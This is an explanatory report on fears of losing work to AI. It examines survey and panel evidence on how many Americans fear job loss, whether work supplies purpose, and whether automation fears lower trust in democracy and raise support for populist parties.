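# Fear of losing work to AI and the purpose people find in work

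## The claim that AI will take purpose along with jobs

Automation anxiety is the fear that machines will replace one's own work or other people's. It is at least two centuries old, and for much of that time people voiced it mainly as a fear of poverty. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) can write, program and analyse, people also worry that those who lose their work will lose their sense of purpose, and that money will not make up for it. Some researchers also link automation to declines in religious belief and trust in institutions.

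The worry that AI will take away people's purpose is easy to find in print, and the public seems to share it. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, treats retirees as a preview of life without work for people who have enough money. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that fears about AI concern human agency and purpose, so even a cure for cancer would not calm them. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of US adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, found that Americans fear AI will hollow out the meaning of work. The survey is good evidence that people have this fear, but showing whether they are right would take different evidence.

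### Six claims in one

Picture a town where most families depend on one factory, and suppose the owner automates production and closes it. A year later a former machinist has stopped going to church, believes nothing the government tells him, and says his life has no point any more. This sounds like a single story, but it contains at least six claims:

1. AI and other machines can replace human work.
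2. People fear that this will happen.
3. The fear, or the automation itself, lowers trust in institutions and religious faith.
4. Work gives people purpose.
5. People who lose their work lose that purpose.
6. Nothing else would replace it.

The prediction that AI will take away purpose is true only if machines replace human work, work gives people purpose, losing a job takes that purpose away, and nothing else replaces it. It does not depend on whether people fear losing their jobs, but that fear can do harm even where no jobs are lost. If a factory owner spends ten years talking about robots, for example, workers may stop trusting their employer and their government even if the robots never arrive.

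*What is Work For?* (2026) describes a worker who keeps a job that AI has changed and receives government compensation, but still loses status and the satisfaction of doing the work. It adds that people who feel they are losing social status may turn to anti-establishment parties. Voting for such a party plausibly goes together with distrusting the courts or the press, but the two are different.

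People who find purpose in their work do not always lose that purpose when the work ends. A machinist who found it in a factory for thirty years may, after a bad winter, find as much in training the town's young footballers. Someone who never thought much of a job, on the other hand, may discover only after losing it that it gave their week structure.

The claim that nothing else would replace work as a source of purpose is the hardest to test, because today's unemployed live among people who have jobs. An unemployed machinist stays at home while his neighbours go to work, and part of what he feels may come from that contrast. Nobody can yet observe how he would feel in a town where his neighbours didn't need to work either.

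### What the words mean

Psychologists have long disagreed about what meaning in life is, but *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* reports a tentative consensus that it has three parts. Purpose is the drive to pursue one's own goals. Mattering, or significance, is the judgement that one's life is worth living. Coherence is the sense that the events of one's life fit together and can be understood. The machinist could lose purpose and keep the other two. He has nothing to finish by Friday, but he still matters to his daughters and understands how he got where he is.

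Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of how well their life is going, and it can differ from their sense of meaning. A retired nurse with a small pension and bad knees might rate her life a five out of ten, yet spend three days a week sitting with dying patients at a hospice and have no doubt about what her life is for. A clerk who earns well and likes his house might rate his life an eight, though his work bores him and he sees little point in it or in much else. If AI takes the clerk's job, his satisfaction may drop sharply with his income while his sense of meaning, already low, hardly changes. A researcher who measured only satisfaction might wrongly conclude that the clerk had lost his purpose.

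The nurse's work-based meaning, the part of her meaning in life that comes from her work, was once large. It may now be close to nothing, yet her life as a whole means as much to her as before.

| Concept | What it covers | Sample survey item |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning in life | The sense that one's life has a point, makes sense and matters | "I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful" |
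| Purpose | The first part of meaning: having a point or aim | "My life has a clear sense of purpose" |
| Life satisfaction | An overall rating of how well life is going | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole, from 0 to 10? |
| Work-based meaning | The part of meaning in life that comes from work | How far do you agree that your work helps to make your life meaningful? |
| Institutional trust | Confidence that bodies such as government, courts, the press and employers will do their job | How much confidence do you have in the courts? |
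| Religiosity | How religious a person is, by belief, practice, affiliation or the importance they give religion | How important is religion in your life? |

The items on meaning and purpose come from the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, a widely used set of ten statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The other rows give typical wordings. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* explains that the questionnaire separates the presence of meaning from the search for it, so a person searching for a mission in life does not automatically count as lacking one. Statements about purpose and about the rest of meaning go into the same "presence" score, so a fall in that score could reflect a loss of either.

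Wording can cause problems even within one scale. *Gratitude practice helps undergraduates who experienced an earthquake in China find meaning* dropped the statement "My life has no clear purpose" because students' answers to it matched their other answers poorly. Measuring religiosity raises a similar but larger problem. If families leave the town after the closure, its churches will be emptier, even though those families may believe exactly what they did before.

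### From the Luddites to AI

Histories of automation anxiety usually start with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, but opposition to machines explains less of their revolt than their reputation suggests. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) points out that the Nottingham rioters cared more about low wages and working practices than about the machines themselves, and that in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the Yorkshire wool-croppers clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

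Mass unemployment did not follow. The machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later for workers in new industries. But factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade within about a generation. Mokyr and colleagues add that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

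Critics of the factories in that period thought repetitive work degraded the people who did it, which is nearly the opposite of today's moral worry. Adam Smith had already warned that a life spent on a few simple operations makes a person "stupid and ignorant". The idea that having no work at all might degrade people became prominent much later, in books such as Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952).

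The economist John Maynard Keynes considered both unemployment and the loss of purpose in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that his readers would hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which he defined as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this would be temporary. He dreaded the success that would follow, when people would have plenty of leisure and no longer have to struggle for subsistence, and mankind would "be deprived of its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was thin, mostly his impressions of the idle rich and of bored wives in well-to-do households, but his argument was almost the same as the present-day claim about AI.

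American alarm about automation peaked in the early 1960s. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in March that computers combined with self-regulating machines had created a system of almost unlimited output that "requires progressively less human labor". Official unemployment was about 5.5 percent, but the committee believed that about twice as many people wanted work as the official count showed. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), warned that machines would also take over office work such as sorting, filing and calculating.

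Johnson set up a commission, which was less alarmed. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress blamed persistent unemployment on weak demand for goods and services, and summed up its view in a phrase that economists still repeat: "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The fall in unemployment from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, brought about by faster growth, supported this view. But the commission also found that technology does much to determine which places and people unemployment hits. Its chairman singled out one-industry communities, where a closure could push the whole place into distress. Coal-mining employment had fallen by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and he called Appalachia evidence of the nation's failure to cope. A factory town can be in serious trouble even when the country as a whole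 has plenty of jobs.

The fear returned in the 2010s as software and robots improved. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gave the standard economist's reply, that automating some tasks tends to raise the value of the tasks that remain. For example, cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, so the number of US tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Autor accepted that no one could tell from the past what better machines would do, and his optimism rested partly on how hard it was to automate judgement, flexibility and common sense.

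Experts still disagree on this point. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On employment, 47.8 percent of the basic disagreements were over forecasts, 37.8 percent were over causes, and only 6.7 percent were over values. Optimists cited historical precedent, while many pessimists replied that AI can automate thinking itself, so the old pattern need not repeat. Podcast guests are a narrow group, and they were mostly debating jobs and income. Values and definitions played a larger part when the same guests discussed AI companions, and they are likely to do so in arguments over whether a hobby or a friendship could really replace work.

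### What AI can do at work in late 2026

Autor's reassurance about judgement and common sense has quickly become less convincing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

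Tests on ordinary office work show how much of the gap remains. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A second round included their successors, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks come from one small research organisation, so the results may not apply to other workplaces. Employers can also cut staff before a machine can do a whole job. If software takes over half the work of ten clerks, five may be enough, unless the lower cost brings in more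 business, as it did for the banks.

Automation could also now affect more of the jobs that people find meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates from 2013 and 2023. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate were those that people found less satisfying and less meaningful, so automation looked like a relief as much as a threat. The 2023 estimates, which take in large language models, no longer show this pattern, and teachers, therapists and senior executives are among those whose tasks AI could do. These estimates measure AI exposure, meaning how far AI is used in a job or could do its tasks, so a high score for teachers does not mean that schools will dismiss them.

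### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose that researchers come to the factory town a year after the closure and interview a thousand adults once. On the seven-point purpose item, people with jobs average 5.1 and people without jobs average 4.4. Losing work may have lowered the average among people without jobs. But people with little sense of purpose may also have searched less hard for a new job, or poor health may have caused some people to lose both their work and their sense of purpose. The same problem arises with fear and trust, because someone who already distrusts the government may be quicker to believe that nobody will protect their job. A one-time survey is a good way to measure how common a fear or belief is, but on its own it provides little evidence about cause.

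A panel study follows the same people over time. If the researchers had also interviewed the workers before the closure, they could compare each worker's sense of purpose before and after, and lasting differences between workers in temperament or upbringing would no longer distort the result. Adding a similar town whose factory stayed open would improve the study further. Suppose average purpose falls from 5.3 to 4.6 in the first town and from 5.3 to 5.1 in the second. The second town's drop of 0.2 presumably reflects changes that affected both towns, so the closure would account for the remaining 0.5 in the first, provided the two towns would otherwise have changed alike.

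A closure is a particularly good test because everyone loses their job at once, so the result does not depend on whom a manager chose to dismiss. But if workers had already heard rumours of the closure by the first interview, the "before" score is too low and the measured fall too small. People who move away also often drop out of panel studies, and they are quite possibly the ones who coped best.

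Random assignment means that chance decides who gets what. Researchers cannot close factories at random, but they can randomly choose who gets a place in a job scheme, or who reads an article about robots before answering questions about trust. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything except what they were assigned, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the assignment. This is the strongest evidence about cause, but also the narrowest. Reading an article for five minutes cannot reproduce ten years of worrying that a factory will close, and its effect may be gone by the evening. A job scheme provides a wage, company and a timetable together. If people given places report more purpose, researchers will know that the scheme helped, but not which part of it helped, unless they also gave some unemployed people the money without the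 job.

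## How many people fear losing their work to AI

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who fear AI's effect on work ranges from about one in five to about four in five, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. They sometimes ask about the country's jobs and sometimes about the respondent's own. They may ask whether people are worried, how likely they think a job loss is, or, in a few cases, whether it has already happened.

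### The country's jobs and one's own

The figures are highest when surveys ask about the whole country. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, 5 percent expected more jobs and 10 percent expected little difference (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). When Gallup and Bentley University asked about the next ten years, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In the Elon University survey, 83 percent expected a net loss. Americans are unusually pessimistic about this, ranking third among the countries Pew surveyed, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

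All of these answers are forecasts about the economy, and people can make them without being afraid. A retired dentist who expects 3 percent fewer jobs in 2046 gives Pew the same answer as a young translator who expects half of all jobs to disappear.

YouGov, a polling firm, surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64 percent nationally. Anthropic counted everyone who chose any point above the lowest, so the 64 percent includes people who were only "somewhat worried", as well as people with no job to lose, such as a pensioner worried about her grandson.

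Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. Gallup has repeatedly asked workers whether they worry about certain things "happening to you, personally, in the near future" (Gallup, 2023), including technology making their job obsolete. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent worried about this in 2026. Slightly fewer, 24 percent, worried about being laid off, according to a summary of the same poll by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). So at least a few of those who fear obsolescence do not expect it to cost them their job soon. They may expect their skills to lose value or their work to get duller.

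The Philadelphia Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, asked the same people both kinds of question in its Labor, Income, Finances, and Expectations (LIFE) survey, so the survey is the cleanest measure of the gap. Between 23 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, 2,632 employed adults rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that "Artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting my personal job and career opportunities" and that "Artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting the job market overall".

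The bank sums up the answers in a diffusion index, which is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree:

- Own job: 27 − 47 = −20
- Job market: 62.9 − 13.0 = +49.9

The index can run from −100, if everybody disagrees, to +100, if everybody agrees. It shows which way a group leans, but not how many people agree. A group would score −20 if 40 percent agreed and 60 percent disagreed, but also if nobody agreed, 20 percent disagreed and everyone else was neutral. The statements cover good effects as well as bad ones, and only effects that people see now. An accountant whose skill with AI won her a promotion should agree with the first statement, while a clerk who expects to lose his job next year might disagree.

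Workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but think their own is safe may be right on both counts. If AI were about to eliminate one job in ten, and everybody knew which ones, all workers would be right to expect fewer jobs, and 90 percent would also be right to think their own was safe. To find out whether people underestimate their own risk, researchers need numerical estimates of that risk that they can average and compare with what later happens.

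### From worry to probability

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the US in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked for "the probability (0-100%) that you will lose your job due to generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) within two years. The average answer was 20 percent. It was 25 percent among people who used generative AI at work and 18 percent among other workers. They put the question to all workers only in the last wave, so the figure for non-users comes from that wave alone.

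The average gives a poor picture of the typical worker. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, as did 40 percent of users. If five out of ten workers answer 2 percent, three answer 20, one answers 50 and one answers 80, their average is 20 percent, even though half of them see almost no danger.

In February 2026, Gallup polled 23,717 employees (WICPA, *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds*, 2026), and 18 percent thought their job was likely to disappear within five years (Carrier Management, 2026). That figure is a share of people, whereas the 20 percent in Hartley and colleagues' survey is an average of probabilities. If every worker in the country put their risk at 20 percent, Gallup's figure would be zero because nobody would call losing their job likely.

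Hartley and colleagues call the fear of losing work to AI strikingly high because it is comparable to the risk workers see of losing their jobs for any reason. They cite a New York Fed survey in which workers put that risk at 13 percent, and other estimates of 16 to 18 percent. But those figures cover one year, while the 20 percent figure for AI covers two. Spread evenly, a 20 percent risk over two years is about 10.6 percent a year (0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 0.8). That is still 60 to 80 percent of the risk from all causes, so the fear is remarkable, but less so than they suggest.

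### Feared and reported job losses

Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed US adults, conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2026, on how AI had already affected their employment. About 3 percent said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, and 95 percent said they had not. About 6 percent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent had received a promotion they connected with it.

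The feared 20 percent covers two years, so the 3 percent has to be scaled to two years for comparison. Respondents could take "since 2023" to mean since the start of that year, about 43 months, or since its end, about 31 months. The scaled figure is 1.7 percent on the first reading and 2.3 percent on the second. Workers therefore expect AI to take jobs at about ten times the rate they have reported so far.

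Dixon's sample leaves out the jobless, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. But adding them would not close the gap on its own. Official unemployment was 4.1 percent at the time, so even if every unemployed person had lost their last job to AI, the total would rise only to about 7 percent, or between 4 and 5.5 percent over two years. This calculation leaves out people who had given up looking for work, and the workforce was shrinking that summer.

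*U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, reports on a Gallup survey from early 2026 that asked adults who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1 percent named AI or automation. Many others named restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and AI could have led to any of these without the worker knowing. Dixon notes that AI was reportedly a leading reason for many layoffs in mid-2026. Employers know more than their former staff about why they cut jobs, but some may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad.

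None of this shows that the fears are mistaken. Workers who answered in March 2026 were guessing about the period up to March 2028, and AI is improving fast. Low losses so far are a reason to doubt a forecast of 20 percent, but they can't refute it before that period ends.

### What the job data show

Workers may misjudge why they lost a job, so Hartley and colleagues also looked at job postings and layoffs. They predicted how many people in each occupation use AI, based on how exposed the occupation's tasks are to it. They then checked whether occupations with higher predicted use fared worse after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

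For every ten-percentage-point increase in predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations. The share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 points, from a usual level of around 1.1 percent. Chance could easily produce either result. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the large-scale displacement that people fear. That seems too strong for layoffs, because the margin of error includes a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly share, a third of the usual level.

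One of their checks also gave a different answer. When they used an exposure score from Anthropic, postings fell by 11 percent for every ten points of predicted use, a statistically significant drop. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because the score relies largely on observed use of AI, and firms that are already cutting costs may be the ones that push AI hardest. This objection is fair, but it shows only that the fall might have another cause. They also cite other studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers. Their data on postings end in February 2025 and their data on layoffs in November 2025, so neither covers the effects of the models released in 2026.

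### Who fears most

Educated workers used to worry less than others about losing their jobs to technology. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* found that the share of US workers with a college degree who had this worry rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Among workers without a degree, it stayed at about 24 percent. Newer surveys suggest that educated workers now worry more. In Anthropic's survey, worry about job loss was almost ten points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had never gone beyond high school. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, the index for one's own job was +1.0 among postgraduates and −34.7 among people with at most a high school diploma. This fits what language models do, since they can write and analyse but cannot do physical work. Construction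 workers had the lowest index of any industry, −41.3.

Fear of losing one's own job varies more with age than expectations of job losses across the country. Sputnik reports that 34 percent of workers aged 18 to 44 feared obsolescence in 2026, against 19 percent of those aged 45 and over. Pew found that 72 to 74 percent of both adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 64 expected the country to lose jobs. Older workers may be less afraid because they expect to retire before AI affects their jobs.

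Surveys seem to contradict each other on whether people who use AI are more afraid of losing their jobs. Anthropic found that 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who do not use it at all. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among users, and the fear grew with use. Using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with a 3.2 percentage point higher probability of fearing job loss, even among people in the same broad occupation and with the same education, age, race and gender.

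Both results can be right. Anthropic's question includes worry about other people's jobs, and its comparison does not adjust for differences between users and non-users. Someone who likes new technology may be relaxed about AI in general and still notice that it can do much of her own job. Fear also varies with what people use AI for. Among users with below-median fear, 48.5 percent used it for writing, compared with 33.9 percent of the more fearful, who more often used it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues infer that people grow afraid when they watch AI do the core of their work. That is plausible, but fear could also lead people to use AI, since a programmer who thinks his job is in danger has good reason to learn the tools.

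### Whether fear has risen since 2023

Only repeated questions can show a trend, because a change of wording can move the numbers more than a change of mood.

| Percentage of Americans who | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that technology will make their own job obsolete (workers) | 15 | 22 | – | 20 | 27 | Gallup; Saad |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | – | – | 64 | – | 71 | McClain and Park |
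| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 | McClain and Park |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | McClain and Park |

Fear for one's own job has probably risen since 2023, but the evidence is not strong. Only 491 workers answered Gallup's question in 2023, and with samples of that size, chance can shift the difference between two years by about five points in either direction. So the seven-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is probably real, but the five-point rise since 2023 could be chance. The rise in pessimism about the country's jobs is clearer. Pew found a seven-point rise, and Gallup and Bentley found an increase from 73 to 79 percent in one year, after 75 percent in earlier polls.

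General concern about AI, by contrast, has hardly changed since 2023, so the recent shift among adults as a whole seems to be mainly about work. Young adults, however, have become more worried about both AI in general and its effect on work. Between 2025 and 2026 the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share who expect it to add jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent.

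## Does fear for jobs lower trust in institutions?

People who expect AI to destroy jobs are, on average, less satisfied with democracy. Fear for jobs may lower trust in institutions, as some researchers conclude, but the correlation has at least two other possible explanations.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Fear of losing work may lower trust in institutions. A machinist who expects a robot to replace him may blame the government for letting it happen, and come to doubt that the courts or his employer would treat him any better.

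Distrust of institutions may also increase fear for jobs. Someone who thinks politicians serve the rich has reason to expect that the gains from AI will go to the rich too. The Elon University survey found low confidence that government would help displaced workers, and losing a job is more frightening for people who expect no help. A review of research on public attitudes, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reports that people who have little trust in national institutions tend to extend their scepticism to AI.

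Something else, such as insecure work or lost status, may cause both fear for jobs and low trust. Suppose a factory employs 100 temporary and 100 permanent workers, and 60 of the temporary workers but only 20 of the permanent ones fear for their jobs. Suppose also that fear has no effect on trust, so 30 percent of temporary workers and 60 percent of permanent workers trust the government whether or not they are afraid. A survey would still find that only 37.5 percent of fearful workers trust the government, compared with 50 percent of the others, because most of the fearful workers are temporary.

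If researchers know who has a temporary contract, they can compare temporary workers only with each other, and the gap disappears. A panel study could show whether workers lose trust after they become afraid, or whether distrustful workers become afraid later. An experiment could do better if it gave randomly chosen people a reason to be afraid and then measured their own trust.

### The European survey and two experiments

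The most direct evidence that fear lowers trust comes from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026), which combined a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries with two experiments. Survey respondents who thought AI replaces jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. These differences remained after the study controlled for technology-related, political and sociodemographic factors.

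The controls make it less likely that differences such as age or education explain the link, but they can't show whether fear lowers trust or distrust raises fear. Among people of the same age, education and politics, distrust could still make some more pessimistic about AI than others.

The pessimism was also mild. European respondents averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 3, though ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* describes the average as well above the midpoint. The interviews took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Pessimism was still the more common view in a newer survey of 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

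To test whether the belief causes the dissatisfaction, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read about a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported "greater erosion of trust in democracy" and were less willing to engage politically with future AI. ScienceBlog calls the effect in the British experiment "very large" but gives no figure. The paper's preprint had reported a similar result from 400 Americans, so the finding itself looks solid.

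It is less clear whether participants were reporting their own trust today or predicting how trust would change if the future they had read about came. The word "erosion" suggests a prediction, because it would be a strange thing to report about oneself after a few minutes of reading. The University of Vienna, where two of the three researchers work, describes the result as lower trust in democratic institutions, which sounds like the participants' own trust today.

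A woman with complete faith in the courts could read that AI will replace human labour and answer that people would then lose faith in democracy. Her answer would be a forecast, and her own trust would be unchanged. A very large effect would be less surprising if respondents were making forecasts like this, since a short text can easily change how someone imagines the future but rarely changes how they feel about their parliament.

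The experiments also compared a text about a gloomy future with one about a cheerful future. They had no group that read neither text, so nobody can tell how much the gloomy text lowered trust and how much the cheerful one raised it. Neither the University of Vienna nor LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) mentions later interviews, so there is no evidence that the effect lasted until the next day.

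In these experiments, telling people that AI will replace workers made them give gloomier answers about democracy than telling them it will create jobs. This doesn't establish whether years of worry would make the same people trust their government less. A panel study would be a better way to find out.

### Workers at risk and workers who are afraid

Researchers can also look at people's jobs instead of their beliefs about AI. Jerg (2023), in *New forms of economic risk and political attitudes*, used nine rounds of the European Social Survey, covering 21 countries between 2002 and 2018. Workers rated their trust in their national parliament, politicians and political parties from 0 to 10, and Jerg averaged the three ratings. This average is a narrower measure than institutional trust because it leaves out courts, the press and employers.

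Jerg measured automation risk by how routine an occupation's tasks are. A second measure used the probability that machines will take over the occupation, as estimated by the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. Both measures gave similar results. The table uses the Frey and Osborne estimates, on an assumed scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain automation), which the size of Jerg's numbers implies. Separate questions measured trust in strangers, also on a scale from 0 to 10.

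| Comparison | Political trust | Trust in strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Job certain to be automated, against a job with no risk | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Past unemployment, against none | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Lowest education group, against the highest | −0.60 | −0.67 |

These differences remained after Jerg adjusted for income, age, gender and several other characteristics. The effect of automation risk on political trust is statistically significant but very small. Moving from a job with no risk of automation to one certain to be automated would lower political trust by about 2 percent of its average of 3.85. The effect of past unemployment was almost three times as large.

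Automation risk was also more strongly linked to distrust of strangers than to distrust of politicians. If threatened workers mainly blamed the government, we would expect the opposite pattern, which Jerg did find for past unemployment. The comparison is rough because the analyses of the two kinds of trust used slightly different controls. More generous unemployment benefits weakened the link between automation risk and distrust of strangers, but Jerg concluded that they did not weaken the link with political distrust.

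Another limitation, which Jerg acknowledges, is that each occupation's risk score is fixed. A bank clerk has the same score in 2002 and 2018, although banking software changed a great deal in between. The data can show that people in occupations with high risk scores trust politicians slightly less, but not that they lost trust as the risk grew.

A high score also doesn't mean that a worker is afraid. Kurer and Häusermann (2022), in *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, asked 6,960 workers in eight Western European countries in late 2018 how likely it was that a machine or software would take over their job within ten years. The average answer was 23 percent, but half of the workers said 10 percent or less. Their answers were only moderately related to the two measures Jerg used. Office workers and cleaners worried much less than the Frey and Osborne estimates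 implied, while managers and professionals worried more. Fear of automation can't explain why workers who have never worried about automation distrust parliament.

Kurer and Häusermann asked about voting but did not measure trust. Workers who saw a higher risk to their own job were slightly less likely to have voted in the last general election. The effect was small compared with those of income, education and age, and it appeared mainly among low-skilled and semi-skilled workers. This suggests some withdrawal from politics, though people can also choose not to vote because they are content.

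In a UK experiment, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age adults direct experience of generative AI. These people did not become more worried about their own jobs, and they came to like the technology more. Yet they placed themselves further to the left and supported more progressive social policy, apparently because they were thinking about society as a whole. So using AI can change people's politics without making them more afraid for their jobs. The result is also some evidence against the idea that people grow afraid by watching AI do their work, although a short session with the tools of 2024 is a weak test of it.

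### Lost status and the radical right

Political scientists have studied automation's effect on voting more than its effect on trust. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used panel studies from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to follow people in routine jobs, such as office clerks and machine operators. These jobs still make up about 25 to 30 percent of employment in rich democracies. They are disappearing gradually as more workers leave and fewer enter, and many who hold them stay until retirement.

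This allowed Kurer to separate people who face the threat of job loss from people who have lost their jobs. He compared workers who stayed in routine jobs with those who left by different paths, including unemployment, weighting the groups statistically to make them more alike. He concluded that support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of falling behind other people, not from unemployment or acute hardship. In an earlier conference version, Kurer reported that this support "withers" as soon as workers leave routine jobs, whether they end up better or worse off.

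Kurer's results are good evidence that a threat to a job can matter politically even if the worker keeps the job, but they are weaker evidence about trust. Jerg notes that populist voters do not necessarily have low political trust, and that Scandinavian countries have some of the highest trust in the world but also a steady populist vote. A clerk could vote for a populist party because she wants her old standing back and still expect the courts to treat her fairly.

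Researchers also disagree about how much status workers have lost. Oesch and Vigna compared surveys from eight Western countries between 1987 and 2017 and found no fall in how unskilled workers rated their own social status. These workers were at the bottom in both the 1990s and the 2010s. This weakens the broad claim that the working class has lost status, but it does not refute Kurer, whose routine workers were mostly semi-skilled. *Who Is Left Behind?* supports Kurer's view by measuring people's position in the income distribution. A worker whose pay stays the same while other people's pay rises moves down that ranking without becoming poorer, and the study links this kind of loss to voting for the populist radical right.

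In *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?*, Padilla measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with the capabilities described in AI patents. Across 26 European countries, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical right parties. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through an intermediate factor, pointed to declining political trust and to blaming migration for the effects of technology.

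If this is right, exposure to AI lowers trust, and lower trust leads people to the radical right. But the European Social Survey interviews different people in each round, so Padilla could not track changes in any one person's trust. Some people may first support a radical right party because of migration and then pick up its distrust of politicians. The choice of exposure measure also matters, because *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that current models differ widely in which occupations they rate as vulnerable.

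Beliefs about AI show a similar problem of order. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and predicted what would happen if a company adopted such a tool, including the effects on its profits, prices, wages and hiring. Borwein and colleagues then sorted them into four groups by their pattern of answers:

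- *Substituters* (37.5 percent) expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only firms.
- *Complementers* (33.5 percent) expected it to make workers better at their jobs, though many still expected less hiring.
- *Uncertains* (17 percent) mostly answered that they did not know.
- *Skeptics* (12 percent) expected little to change.

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to support taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, and less likely to support education and retraining. In the United States, they were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to unions.

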